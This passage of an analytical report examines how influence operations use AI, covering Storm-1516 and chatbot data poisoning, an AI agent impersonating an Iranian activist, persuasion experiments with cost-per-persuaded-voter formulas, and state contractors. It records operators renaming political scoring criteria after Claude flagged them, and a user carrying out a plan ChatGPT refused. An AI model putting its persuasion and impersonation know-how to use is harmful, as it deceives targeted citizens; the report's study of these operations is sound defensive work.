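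On average, a story accounted for about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it came out. This is the best evidence here that an operation can get a large response on social media, but the count includes posts that mock or debunk the story, as well as any from fake accounts that repeat it. Linvill described the 11 stories as very well documented, so they may have been more successful than a typical Storm-1516 story. The operation spread them through influencers, so the result doesn't contradict the reach view that an audience has to come from somewhere.

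A few big successes may also matter more than how an operation's stories do on average. In 2026, Meduza reported that US Vice President JD Vance had repeated one of Storm-1516's fabricated stories. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* reports that Western politicians, especially on the far right, have sometimes repeated others. One such repetition can move an operation to Category Five on the Breakout Scale, even if its other stories fail.

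This gives volume a value that average engagement conceals. If each story has a probability *p* that a prominent politician repeats it, the chance of at least one success in *n* stories is:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each story has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 stories have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 200 have an 87 percent chance. Storm-1516 produced fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier. But this calculation assumes that the thousandth story is as likely to succeed as the first. If politicians and influencers tire of the stories, or get into trouble for repeating them, each story's chance of success will fall and the extra volume will bring much less. The 1 percent figure is invented, and a useful estimate would need a full list of the operation's stories, including the ones nobody noticed.

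Harassment doesn't need a large audience. According to the Chinese user's reports, some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up under pressure from the unit. OpenAI could not confirm these claims but took them seriously.

### Writing for search engines and chatbots

Some operations may write mainly for search engines. Storm-1516 appears to have taken over two web domains that once belonged to Armenian organizations. DFRLab suggests that it chose them for their long histories, which can help a site rank higher in search results. The French agency also wanted high search rankings. Low engagement on social media doesn't show whether such operations worked, because the intended readers would arrive later through a search.

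The best-known suspected case is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think publishes mainly to get into AI training data. It may also have other purposes. According to DFRLab's *State Media*, a dashboard that Valentin Châtelet and Amaury Lesplingart launched in April 2025 to track the network shows how the sites get around sanctions on prohibited content. Copies on new sites can keep banned material available even if no chatbot ever uses them.

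The Odessa Journal reports that major chatbots repeated Storm-1516's false stories as fact and cited its websites. Storm-1516 is a different operation from Pravda, and the report doesn't show how often this happens because it gives no count of questions and answers.

The labor view is stronger here than on social media. People have time to read only so many articles, but a program that collects text can take in every one an operation publishes. People may also trust the material more when it comes from a chatbot, which would weaken Simon and Altay's point about unknown sources. Still, someone has to ask a question that the planted articles answer, and good reporting on the same subject may crowd them out, so the operation would probably do best on obscure topics. To find out how well this works, researchers would have to ask chatbots the same questions with and without the Pravda network's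 sites among their sources and count how many answers change, because the number of articles on those sites doesn't show their effect.

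## One-to-one conversations with targets

An operation that talks to people privately needs staff time for each of them, whereas a post takes the same work to write whether two people read it or 2,000.

In the power cable example, suppose an operator spends ten minutes a day on each resident, or 48 people in an eight-hour shift. Conversing with all 40,000 readers of the regional newspaper would take more than 800 operators, about twice the Internet Research Agency's reported staff in 2015. This is probably why mass operations mostly posted in public and saved private messages for people such as rally organizers. One operator could handle both advisers at the energy ministry, so staff time was never an obstacle to targeting them. Cheaper labor matters most for reaching the thousands of people who are worth some attention but not worth part of an operator's salary.

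Romance scams show how much labor it takes to build a relationship with a target. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff found targets and won their trust, and senior staff then took over to take the money. Operators ran dozens of chats at once, for weeks or months, and dropped anyone who seemed poor or unreceptive. If conversations took less labor, an organization could keep talking to the people it now drops.

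The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two supposedly human partners, one of which was an AI agent. The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human operator. About ten of them (46 percent) did what the agent asked, compared with four (18 percent) for the human, though the sample was small.

### An agent that posed as a real activist

The operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition group, is the clearest reported case of an AI agent holding one-to-one conversations with targets for political ends. Its operators had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, and told it in Persian that it was now that man. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know that AI was involved.

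The operation also analyzed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The impersonating accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

People still chose whom to impersonate and what the agent was for. They wrote its standing instructions, including banned words and approved sources. One of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into its memory for others to reuse. At least four of these people worked for the group's official media, and a committee approved material. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but it is unclear whether anyone read its private replies before they went out.

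The effect of these conversations is unknown. Anthropic doesn't report that any contact changed their mind, joined the group or became suspicious. It also doesn't break the 51,944 messages down by sender, so the total doesn't measure how much the agent wrote.

The case is still relevant to the access view, which holds that software cannot produce trust on demand. This agent didn't need to build trust, because it impersonated an activist whose contacts already trusted him. That trust is fragile, though, since one phone call to the real activist could end it.

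In a second case, closer to espionage than to influence, someone aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. The person spoke no Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated replies as they arrived and checked the approach for mistakes. Claude served as interpreter and cultural adviser, but a person still ran the recruitment. Anthropic suspects that a case officer was meant to take over the contacts.

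### How much a conversation changes minds

Experiments give a better idea of what such conversations could achieve. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 AI models that argued for one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

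On average, the versions of the AI moved opinions 9.4 points more than the control did. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so a private exchange can persuade people more than a post. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

Personal information about the participants added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The MEK-aligned operation's profiles may therefore have been more useful for choosing whom to contact than for deciding what to say. However, the experiments didn't test the advantage an impostor gets from knowing the private life of the friend they are impersonating.

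*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, without telling participants which they were talking to. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes, and 19 professional canvassers. AI out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

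The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI provides. AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. A covert agent would also have to write briefly and slowly, because a persona such as a retired fisherman would be hard to believe if it answered every message at once with 300 words. Even then, it would argue about as well as coached championship debaters, whom few influence operations could hire.

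Two American studies compared chatbots with real campaign ads. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found the two about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found newer models more persuasive than the ads. These models raised support for one immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video ad.

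| Experiment | Participants | Effect right after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 10,417 | About 13 points on immigration | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 19,145 | 20 points on immigration, 14 on the minimum wage | Not measured |
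| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | 12.9 points among those surveyed again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the British studies measured movement on a 100-point scale, while the American figures are changes in the share of people who support a policy. The effects are large at first in all four, but they shrink a lot wherever researchers checked again. After 5 to 10 months, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An AI agent could keep talking at little extra cost, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

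Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That was still about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

Some operations are meant to get people to do something, such as attend a rally, whether or not they change their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes didn't predict the effects on behavior, so measures of opinion may overstate or understate what an operation achieves.

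### Strangers who never agreed to talk

Participants in these experiments signed up for a paid study and set aside time for it. A fisherman who gets a message from a schoolteacher he doesn't know may not open it, or may stop after one reply. People who keep talking to a stranger about an undersea cable are also likely to be unusual, perhaps because they are lonely, enjoy arguing or already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that getting people to sustain such discussions outside a survey was a "critical bottleneck."

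Legal political campaigns give some idea of how many strangers reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a chatbot that introduced itself as a virtual assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters on behalf of the liberal candidate. Just over 10,000 answered, or about 1 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If the chatbot changed the votes of 5 percent of those who answered, the candidate would have gained about 500 votes.

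Deseret News (2026) reported that the chatbot needed less than three weeks for those conversations. But a campaign with enough people can also talk to large numbers of voters. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) counted 25,605 one-to-one conversations, in person and by phone, before the state's previous Supreme Court election.

Another company reports similar results. A partner at the firm told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that its 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The partner also said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people texted have a long conversation. The companies sell this service, so the true rates may be lower.

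A covert persona might do better than an openly artificial one, because people may be more willing to answer a neighbor than a chatbot. But posing as a person doesn't seem to help once the conversation is under way. Chen and colleagues found that the same model was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

The best-known and most disputed test on people who had not agreed to take part ran from November 2024 to March 2025, when University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with their opinions. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes the AI's invented identities, which included a trauma counselor and a survivor of sexual assault. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated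 Comments*, the researchers read the comments before posting them, so the experiment still included human review.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes or seriously challenges their view. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, which would mean people earned a delta for one comment in 40 to 80.

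Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical," and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Other researchers therefore can't properly check the comparison with human commenters. The deltas show that unpaid strangers will sometimes concede a point to an undisclosed AI. But these strangers had publicly asked for an argument, and a delta doesn't show what they thought a month later.

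### What one persuaded person costs

Chen and colleagues combined willingness to talk and persuasiveness into a single figure, the cost per persuaded voter. Simon and Altay rely partly on this study for their argument about cost.

To estimate the cost of ordinary campaigning, the researchers used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign staff put the price at about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election. In the experiment, a persuasive video raised support by about 5 percentage points five weeks later, but participants had to watch it. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, persuading one person costs about $100.

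For chatbots, the researchers paid for real conversations and assumed that 5 percent of the people who talked would be persuaded, the same share as in the experiment. AI cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the other spending went to finding people to talk to.

| How people joined | Cost per conversation | Divided by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads and a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
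| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers cut the ad's effect by 99 percent and didn't cut the chatbot's. They acknowledge this, and they noticed that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific. With the experts' median of 14 percent, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. An unpaid conversation costs about 74 times as much as an ad view, so it has to be about 74 times as effective in real life to match the ad's cost per persuaded voter. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, newer models were about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as an ad.

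A slightly fuller formula shows how much depends on people's willingness to talk:

*cost per persuaded person = (a ÷ (s × c) + k) ÷ e*

Here *a* is the cost of inviting one person, *s* is the share of invited people who start a conversation, *c* is the share of those who then continue it, *k* is the cost of holding the conversation, and *e* is the share of people who change their view as a result. The ads that offered a reward cost $96.35 and reached 8,253 people, or 1.2 cents per person. Of those, 102 wrote something (*s* = 1.2 percent) and 73 of them wrote again (*c* = 72 percent). If only the 73 count as conversations, and the cost of the rewards is still included, the cost per persuaded person rises from $53 to $73.

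The next table compares AI with a human operator at different values of *s × c*, the share of invited people who start and continue. It keeps the 1.2 cents and the 5 percent effect, and assumes no rewards. The operator earns Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour and spends 14 minutes on each conversation, the median in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 opinion experiments, so each conversation costs $1.28 in wages.

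| Invited people who start and continue | Cost with an operator | Cost with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $28 | $3.40 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | $50 | $25 | 50% |
| 1 in 300 | $98 | $73 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $266 | $241 | 9% |

The third row is close to what the unpaid Meta ads achieved, if they cost the same per person reached. An operator who handles several chats at once would cost less than the table assumes, and one who writes fluently in a foreign language would cost more. If 1 percent of people change their view instead of 5 percent, every cost is five times as high, but the savings stay the same.

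The labor view and the reach view can therefore both be right about private conversation. Wages are most of the cost when people readily talk, and AI removes nearly all of them. When hardly anyone talks, most of the money is spent finding people, so replacing the operator saves little. Reply rates in American campaigns are mostly near the middle of the table, where AI roughly halves the cost of persuading one person. Halving the cost still doesn't put millions of people within reach. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that showing their ad to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 voters.

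An operation can avoid the cost of finding people by impersonating someone its targets already trust, as the MEK-aligned one did. If it didn't have to recruit anyone and the effect were still 5 percent, each persuaded person would cost about $26 with a human operator and $1 with AI. But the activist had a limited number of contacts, so the operation would have to impersonate someone else to reach more people.

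## Planning, approval and reporting

In the cases that investigators have described, people still set the aims of influence operations, though it is often hard to tell whether they have to or prefer to. For example, somebody had to choose the Iranian activist before an AI agent could pose as that person. A decision like that may take an afternoon, but a manager then has to turn it into instructions, check that staff follow them and tell the sponsor how it went. AI now does much of this office work.

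### Office work that AI has taken over

Anthropic banned accounts at three Iranian state-aligned institutions: an organization that works through cultural attachés abroad, a regional propaganda office with a command room in a Mashhad seminary, and a cultural observatory. Their staff had Claude draft doctrine manuals, campaign plans, a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence projects, and target databases naming international officials and Iranian opposition figures. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed program office. This is an estimate of the work involved, not of jobs lost, and some of the manuals might not exist if people had had to write them.

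The Mashhad office also kept people on work that AI could do. Its "content factory" used dozens of activists to rewrite the security services' public reports in the voices of different personas. Claude was already turning official bulletins into tailored content for these institutions in six languages, so a lack of suitable software can't fully explain the use of activists. The activists may have been cheap, or had followers of their own. All three institutions also cited a state doctrine that producing propaganda is a religious duty, so taking part may have been a goal in itself.

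In the Central African Republic, the Russian coordinator at the radio station Lengo Songo used Claude for personnel work. Claude drafted job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent." It also drafted the partly political criteria that the coordinator used to score employees' articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the coordinator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. AI made human writers easier to supervise in this case, which could give an employer a reason to keep them. Claude doesn't seem to have set the station's strategy. The coordinator reused templates, which suggests that people had done most of the planning before they consulted Claude.

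Other managers used standing instruction files to avoid repeating themselves. In the UAE-directed campaign, a single doctrine file gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. The MEK-aligned operation kept its rules in memory files that its AI agent read in every workspace, so the people producing content did not need to coordinate with or even know one another. One of the people Anthropic caught was preparing a course on this kind of workflow.

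Such a file contains only decisions that somebody has already made. When events change, a person has to notice and update the file, or the agent will keep following the old instructions. The MEK-aligned group also kept reviewing the results. Besides the approval committee, it had content correctors who passed material to managers. In the No Bell operation, which placed pro-Russian articles in African media, a manager sent edits and detailed feedback on articles that ChatGPT had helped write.

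### The Chinese unit's staff and methods

The Chinese "cyber special operations" had the largest claimed staff of any operation in the AI companies' 2026 reports. According to OpenAI, the user who had ChatGPT polish the status reports claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and that other provinces had similar teams. The user also described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, mainly with open-weight models on the teams' own computers.

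OpenAI could check only some of these claims:

| The user's claim | What OpenAI could establish |
|---|---|
| 300 operators in one province | Nothing beyond the user's own reports |
| More than 100 tactics | Public traces that matched some of them |
| Local use of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and other models | Could not confirm it, though it had caught other users in China trying to use open-weight models |
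| A campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi | Matching hashtags and memes on several sites from late October 2025 |
| A fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian | A matching X account, and a 2023 Voice of America report of such a campaign |
| Thousands of false complaints to X about the dissident Hui Bo | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints |
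| Operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Could not check offline activity |

The staff seems large partly because the unit did much more than post. The user said plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and police arrested and interrogated a woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. AI can't do either job. The user also described millions of posts on Chinese networks and only tens of thousands on foreign ones, so the foreign posts that drew little response were a small part of the work. The figure of 300 is therefore a poor guide to how many people a foreign influence operation needs.

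The Takaichi campaign shows that this unit depended little on ChatGPT for planning. In mid-October 2025 the user submitted a plan with six elements and asked for help refining it. ChatGPT refused, but by the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had broadly followed five of the six elements. The refusal may have left the plan less polished, but experienced staff could already write one, and they may have had help from other models.

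It is less obvious why the user took the reports to ChatGPT. This showed an American company what the unit was working on, even though the user claimed that local teams had their own models. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better reports, and the user cared more about pleasing a superior than about keeping the work secret.

### Trolling Stone's daily quotas

Trolling Stone, the campaign in defense of the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, divided its work among people in several countries. OpenAI traced parts of it to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and connected the Pakistani part to a for-hire contractor. The user there asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the contractor to send daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague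 of the Pakistani user. Those instructions also gave the expected number of posts per day.

AI translated the orders and helped fill them, but people set the quota and checked on the contractor. A quota makes sense when a client can't watch the work, because it lets the client check whether the contractor delivered the posts, though not whether anyone cared about them.

Quotas also become less informative as writing takes less time. At the midpoint speeds in Musser's cost analysis, writing 20 posts by hand takes 80 minutes. Reviewing enough AI drafts to get 20 usable ones takes about 14 minutes if 95 percent are usable. A client could once infer from the quota that somebody had spent over an hour on each account. The client can now infer much less, and may need more supervision to find out what work was done for the money.

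### Why a sponsor might keep people in charge

Suppose an AI agent could run the whole power cable campaign. It might learn from replies that attacks on local mayors spread best, and then attack even the one mayor who opposes the cable. If a newspaper traced the posts, the government behind them would face the scandal. A sponsor may therefore want a person to approve each theme, however capable the agent is. That person would have less to check if agents became more reliable, but somebody would still have to answer for the result.

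Sponsors of covert campaigns have a good reason not to use ChatGPT or Claude, because a company that hosts an AI model can see what its users ask for, as the Chinese user's case shows. They can still automate by running an open-weight model on their own computers. People are also a security risk because they take notes, change jobs and talk to reporters, so a sponsor who cares most about secrecy may prefer a smaller staff.

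Managers may also protect jobs because their own rank or budget depends on those jobs, as Musser suggested of government departments. A contractor may have the same motive, depending on how the sponsor pays. For example, a contractor might spend $100,000 a month on writers and be able to cut that by 80 percent with AI. If the sponsor covers its costs and adds 10 percent, automation reduces the contractor's monthly profit from $10,000 to $2,000. If the sponsor pays a fixed $110,000 a month, automation raises the profit from $10,000 to $90,000, unless the sponsor notices and renegotiates.

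A sponsor with no good measure of success can't tell whether a team of 100 achieves more than a team of ten with AI, so it has little reason to insist on either. The number of people who stay can then depend on habit and internal politics.

Large state bureaucracies don't always protect their headcount. Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit does surveillance, however, and influence work is harder to assess than a finished dossier, which a supervisor can read and judge.

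### What the Social Design Agency's files show

Researchers can test some of these motives using two leaks from the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin's contractor. Thomas Rid examined the first leak, about 3,000 files, and discussed it in Jurecic, Rid and Patja's *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (2024). He put the agency's staff at just over 100, of whom 20 to 25 monitored the press and online debates in target countries.

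There is strong evidence that the agency measured its results poorly. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. Some internal reports put the staff's boasts about being exposed by Western media ahead of any figures for what they had done. Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. He found the agency's record-keeping so careless that he would not accept its claims of credit as proof that it had done the work.

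The agency's formal targets were no better. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a list of performance indicators under which a German project would count as successful if the far-right AfD polled at 20 percent. Support for a party depends on far more than Russian comments and memes, so the agency could have met this target without influencing anyone. After the 2024 European Parliament elections, it claimed "a serious success" on social media because the right had gained seats, though its staff warned in the same document that far-right gains would not necessarily help Russia.

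Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied the same leak in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and also found that others had overestimated the campaign's impact. The agency used Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. But press coverage may have some value as a measure of success. Laine and colleagues, who reported on the second leak in 2026, quote a message arguing that taking part in more influence campaigns strengthens Russia's image as a global power. If the Kremlin wants that image, a list of alarmed headlines is fair evidence of success.

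Measuring and proving results also took work. According to Rid, staff usually took a screenshot of each comment right after posting it, and the delay varied in a way that suggested they did both by hand. They can't have done this for most of the 33.9 million comments the agency claimed for early 2024. Even so, some work that looks like an effort to influence Europeans was done to convince the Kremlin of the agency's results.

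The evidence that managers protected headcount is much weaker. The agency did try to grow, and one plan called for a new center in Kaliningrad with its own content, monitoring, legal and translation units. Cardiff University's *Putin's 'Little Grey Men'* (2024) reports that a small number of Russian "political technologists" have won status and riches from state-directed operations. But a manager can gain status from a bigger budget without a bigger staff. Laine and colleagues describe officials who controlled the agency's funding, but not how they calculated it, so it is unclear whether automation would raise or lower the agency's profit.

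The agency's plans suggest that it was happy to sell automation to its client and wasn't trying to keep every task in human hands. Rid found only one mention of AI use in the first leak, a 2023 memo about making memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. The second leak lists eight projects for 2026, including an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany and an "AI News" project to make hundreds of videos for France. The knowledge base already held more than 200,000 pages. A planned database would track nearly 10,000 opinion leaders' accounts and could take over some of the monitoring team's work.

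Approval stayed with officials throughout. The agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 meetings with the presidential administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In the later chats, official Sofia Zakharova oversaw funding and at one point was waiting for approval from Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. According to *Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, some reports may have gone to Putin. This attention is consistent with sponsors wanting to control political risk, although officials would also want to watch a contractor that exaggerates its results.

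Their supervision made secrecy harder. After the first leak, Zakharova demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings. By June 2025 someone was reporting to her on Gambashidze's movements, and on plans to disconnect the webcams and microphones in office laptops. The chats about these precautions then leaked too. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the first leak, and Rid thought the agency's security was poor enough for several outsiders to have got in. Fewer meetings and progress reports would have left any intruders less to find, though replacing staff with software would not have kept them out.

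### Private firms and their clients

Small private firms have less reason to keep people in these jobs. The owner of an advertising agency pays wages out of the firm's income and gains no rank from a large staff. The French agency ran its 70 news sites from a single Claude account, and the Bangladeshi and Kenyan operations each needed only one person. Some firms also use automation as a selling point. The Turkish company behind the Malaysian election platform advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem." If firms like these win business from state agencies, the agencies' reluctance to automate may matter less over time.

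These firms haven't solved the problem of measurement, though, and may have made it worse. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views for each politician it promoted, including those from its own fake accounts, so clients would have seen inflated totals. For one senior official, the total ran into the millions.

Scams offer a comparison because a scammer can measure success in money. OpenAI found a network, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write daily reports on its targets, including estimates of how much money it could eventually take from each one. The network used an AI chatbot to greet targets, but human operators still took part in later conversations and pressed them to pay. Because this network still employed people despite having a profit motive and a clear measure of success, bureaucratic motives can't explain all the human work that remains. Some of it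 may persist because human labor is cheap, or because managers trust people more when a mistake would lose the target.

A firm's clients may also want to approve articles that the firm itself would happily publish without review. A politician who could lose office over a single article has reason to make approval a condition of the contract, and can do so, while an owner who is paid by the article has no reason to delay 9,000 of them.

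## Editors, influencers and other real people who provide access

A client can insist on approving an article, but someone else has to agree to print it. In the power cable example, one article in the regional newspaper reached far more people than a month of posts by ten writers. If the access view is right, people like the newspaper's editor will keep limiting influence operations after AI has taken over the writing.

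An intermediary can supply an existing audience, a legal identity, physical presence or a reputation, none of which an AI agent can simply generate. A newspaper editor already has readers, and a person with a legal identity can sign a contract or register an association. A resident can lead a march, and a marine biologist with a university post has a reputation that skeptical readers can check. Operations have obtained these things by deceiving people, paying them, or sometimes just using their names.

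### An analyst who did not exist

The No Bell operation placed its articles in African news outlets under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. His photograph matched one of a law student in St. Petersburg.

Code for Africa, a data journalism nonprofit, then traced where the articles had appeared. According to Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), it confirmed 42 articles. At least 27 websites in eight African countries had published them a total of 77 times. (ADF Magazine gives slightly lower counts.) Microsoft's news portal MSN carried at least nine. Godsin's biography also listed a master's degree that the University of Oslo says it doesn't offer, so a single email to the university could have exposed him.

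One article claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. Two Sunday newspapers printed it in September 2025, and a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers repeated the story. The publisher retracted the article after eight days. The newspapers and the YouTube channel gave the operation an audience that its own Facebook pages had failed to build.

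The case of Godsin, a fake journalist, shows that an influence operation can do without a real author. Code for Africa's findings suggest that careless editing is only part of the reason the articles were published. Of the 77 publications, 45 were on platforms associated with one South African group, Independent Media. Code for Africa had reported in 2022 that the group's titles carried articles by another fake journalist 75 times. Thirteen of the 27 websites had appeared in earlier investigations of foreign manipulation, and nine of those actively support Russia. Another site, The South African, had labeled its Godsin article as partner content and later promised tighter control over "paid content". Vanguard also ran Godsin's articles, which were taken down after Code for Africa got in touch.

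Code for Africa left open whether the outlets were victims or willing participants. The answer affects how much AI can help. An agent that sends more pitches will find more editors who don't check, but it won't make more editors sympathetic to Russia. An outlet that sells space can charge the same whoever wrote the article.

The method is older than ChatGPT. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026) identified 35 suspected fake reporters and nine suspected fake experts who had promoted Russian interests in African media since 2021. Real journalists sometimes quoted the experts. The 44 names appeared at 658 web addresses, or roughly ten a month, including some social media posts. The French advertising agency, by comparison, published thousands of articles on its own sites in at most a little over a year. Graphika didn't try to find every case, but the difference suggests that space in other people's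 outlets stays scarce even when writing costs almost nothing.

### Real scholars, used without asking

The International Burke Institute mostly used real scholars, unlike Godsin, who was invented. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The site credited one of the copied articles, a Migration Policy Institute paper, to an Australian professor of food science.

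Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that two of the listed experts had died before the institute was founded. A third, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, said she had no connection with it. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list also included at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute rejects the allegations and told The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research and fully credits its sources.

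AI did only part of this work. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, but OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the site. Meta found AI-generated analysts promoting the institute, as well as attempts to place papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

Despite these borrowed reputations, the operators had only a few hundred followers on Facebook and Instagram after spending about $6,400 on ads there. The Russian-backed network aimed at France and Africa, which posed as local brands, spent about three times as much and had hundreds of times as many followers. Follower counts may be the wrong measure for a think tank, though, since a citation by one journalist or official could matter more than thousands of followers. Aaronson needed only a phone call to refute her false affiliation, but such a claim can last a long time if nobody asks the person named.

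OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. Quiroz-Gutierrez states as fact that they did represent it, but cites OpenAI, so this report follows OpenAI's more cautious wording. If OpenAI's unconfirmed suspicion is right, operators who could generate talking analysts still wanted real people to attend conferences, which would be good evidence for the access view.

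### Speakers at the United Nations

The UAE-directed operation, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to UAE government officials, sought official attention. The person running it had Claude write testimony for two named people to give at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. They were to appear as independent local witnesses to the war in Sudan, and neither speech was to mention the UAE.

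The same person set up a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for the state. They also used the name of a real Sudanese human rights group, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, and compiled dossiers on UN investigators who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether anyone gave the testimony. Its list of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, Anthropic writes that it can't confirm any of it reached the intended audience. The case account is more detailed and cautious, so it is best to treat the delivery as unconfirmed. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the two speakers had agreed to take part or knew who had written their words. Claude could write both speeches, but the plan still depended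 on two real people whose names a diplomat could look up.

Other groups had sought the same kind of standing without generative AI. EU DisinfoLab's *Indian Chronicles* describes a 15-year operation in Brussels and Geneva that revived defunct organizations and used the names of dead people, mainly to discredit Pakistan. In a later investigation, Machado and Alaphilippe found that the Indian news agency ANI was quoting, about twice a week, a think tank that had been legally dissolved in 2014. AI makes the paperwork for such organizations easier to produce.

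### What sponsors pay for

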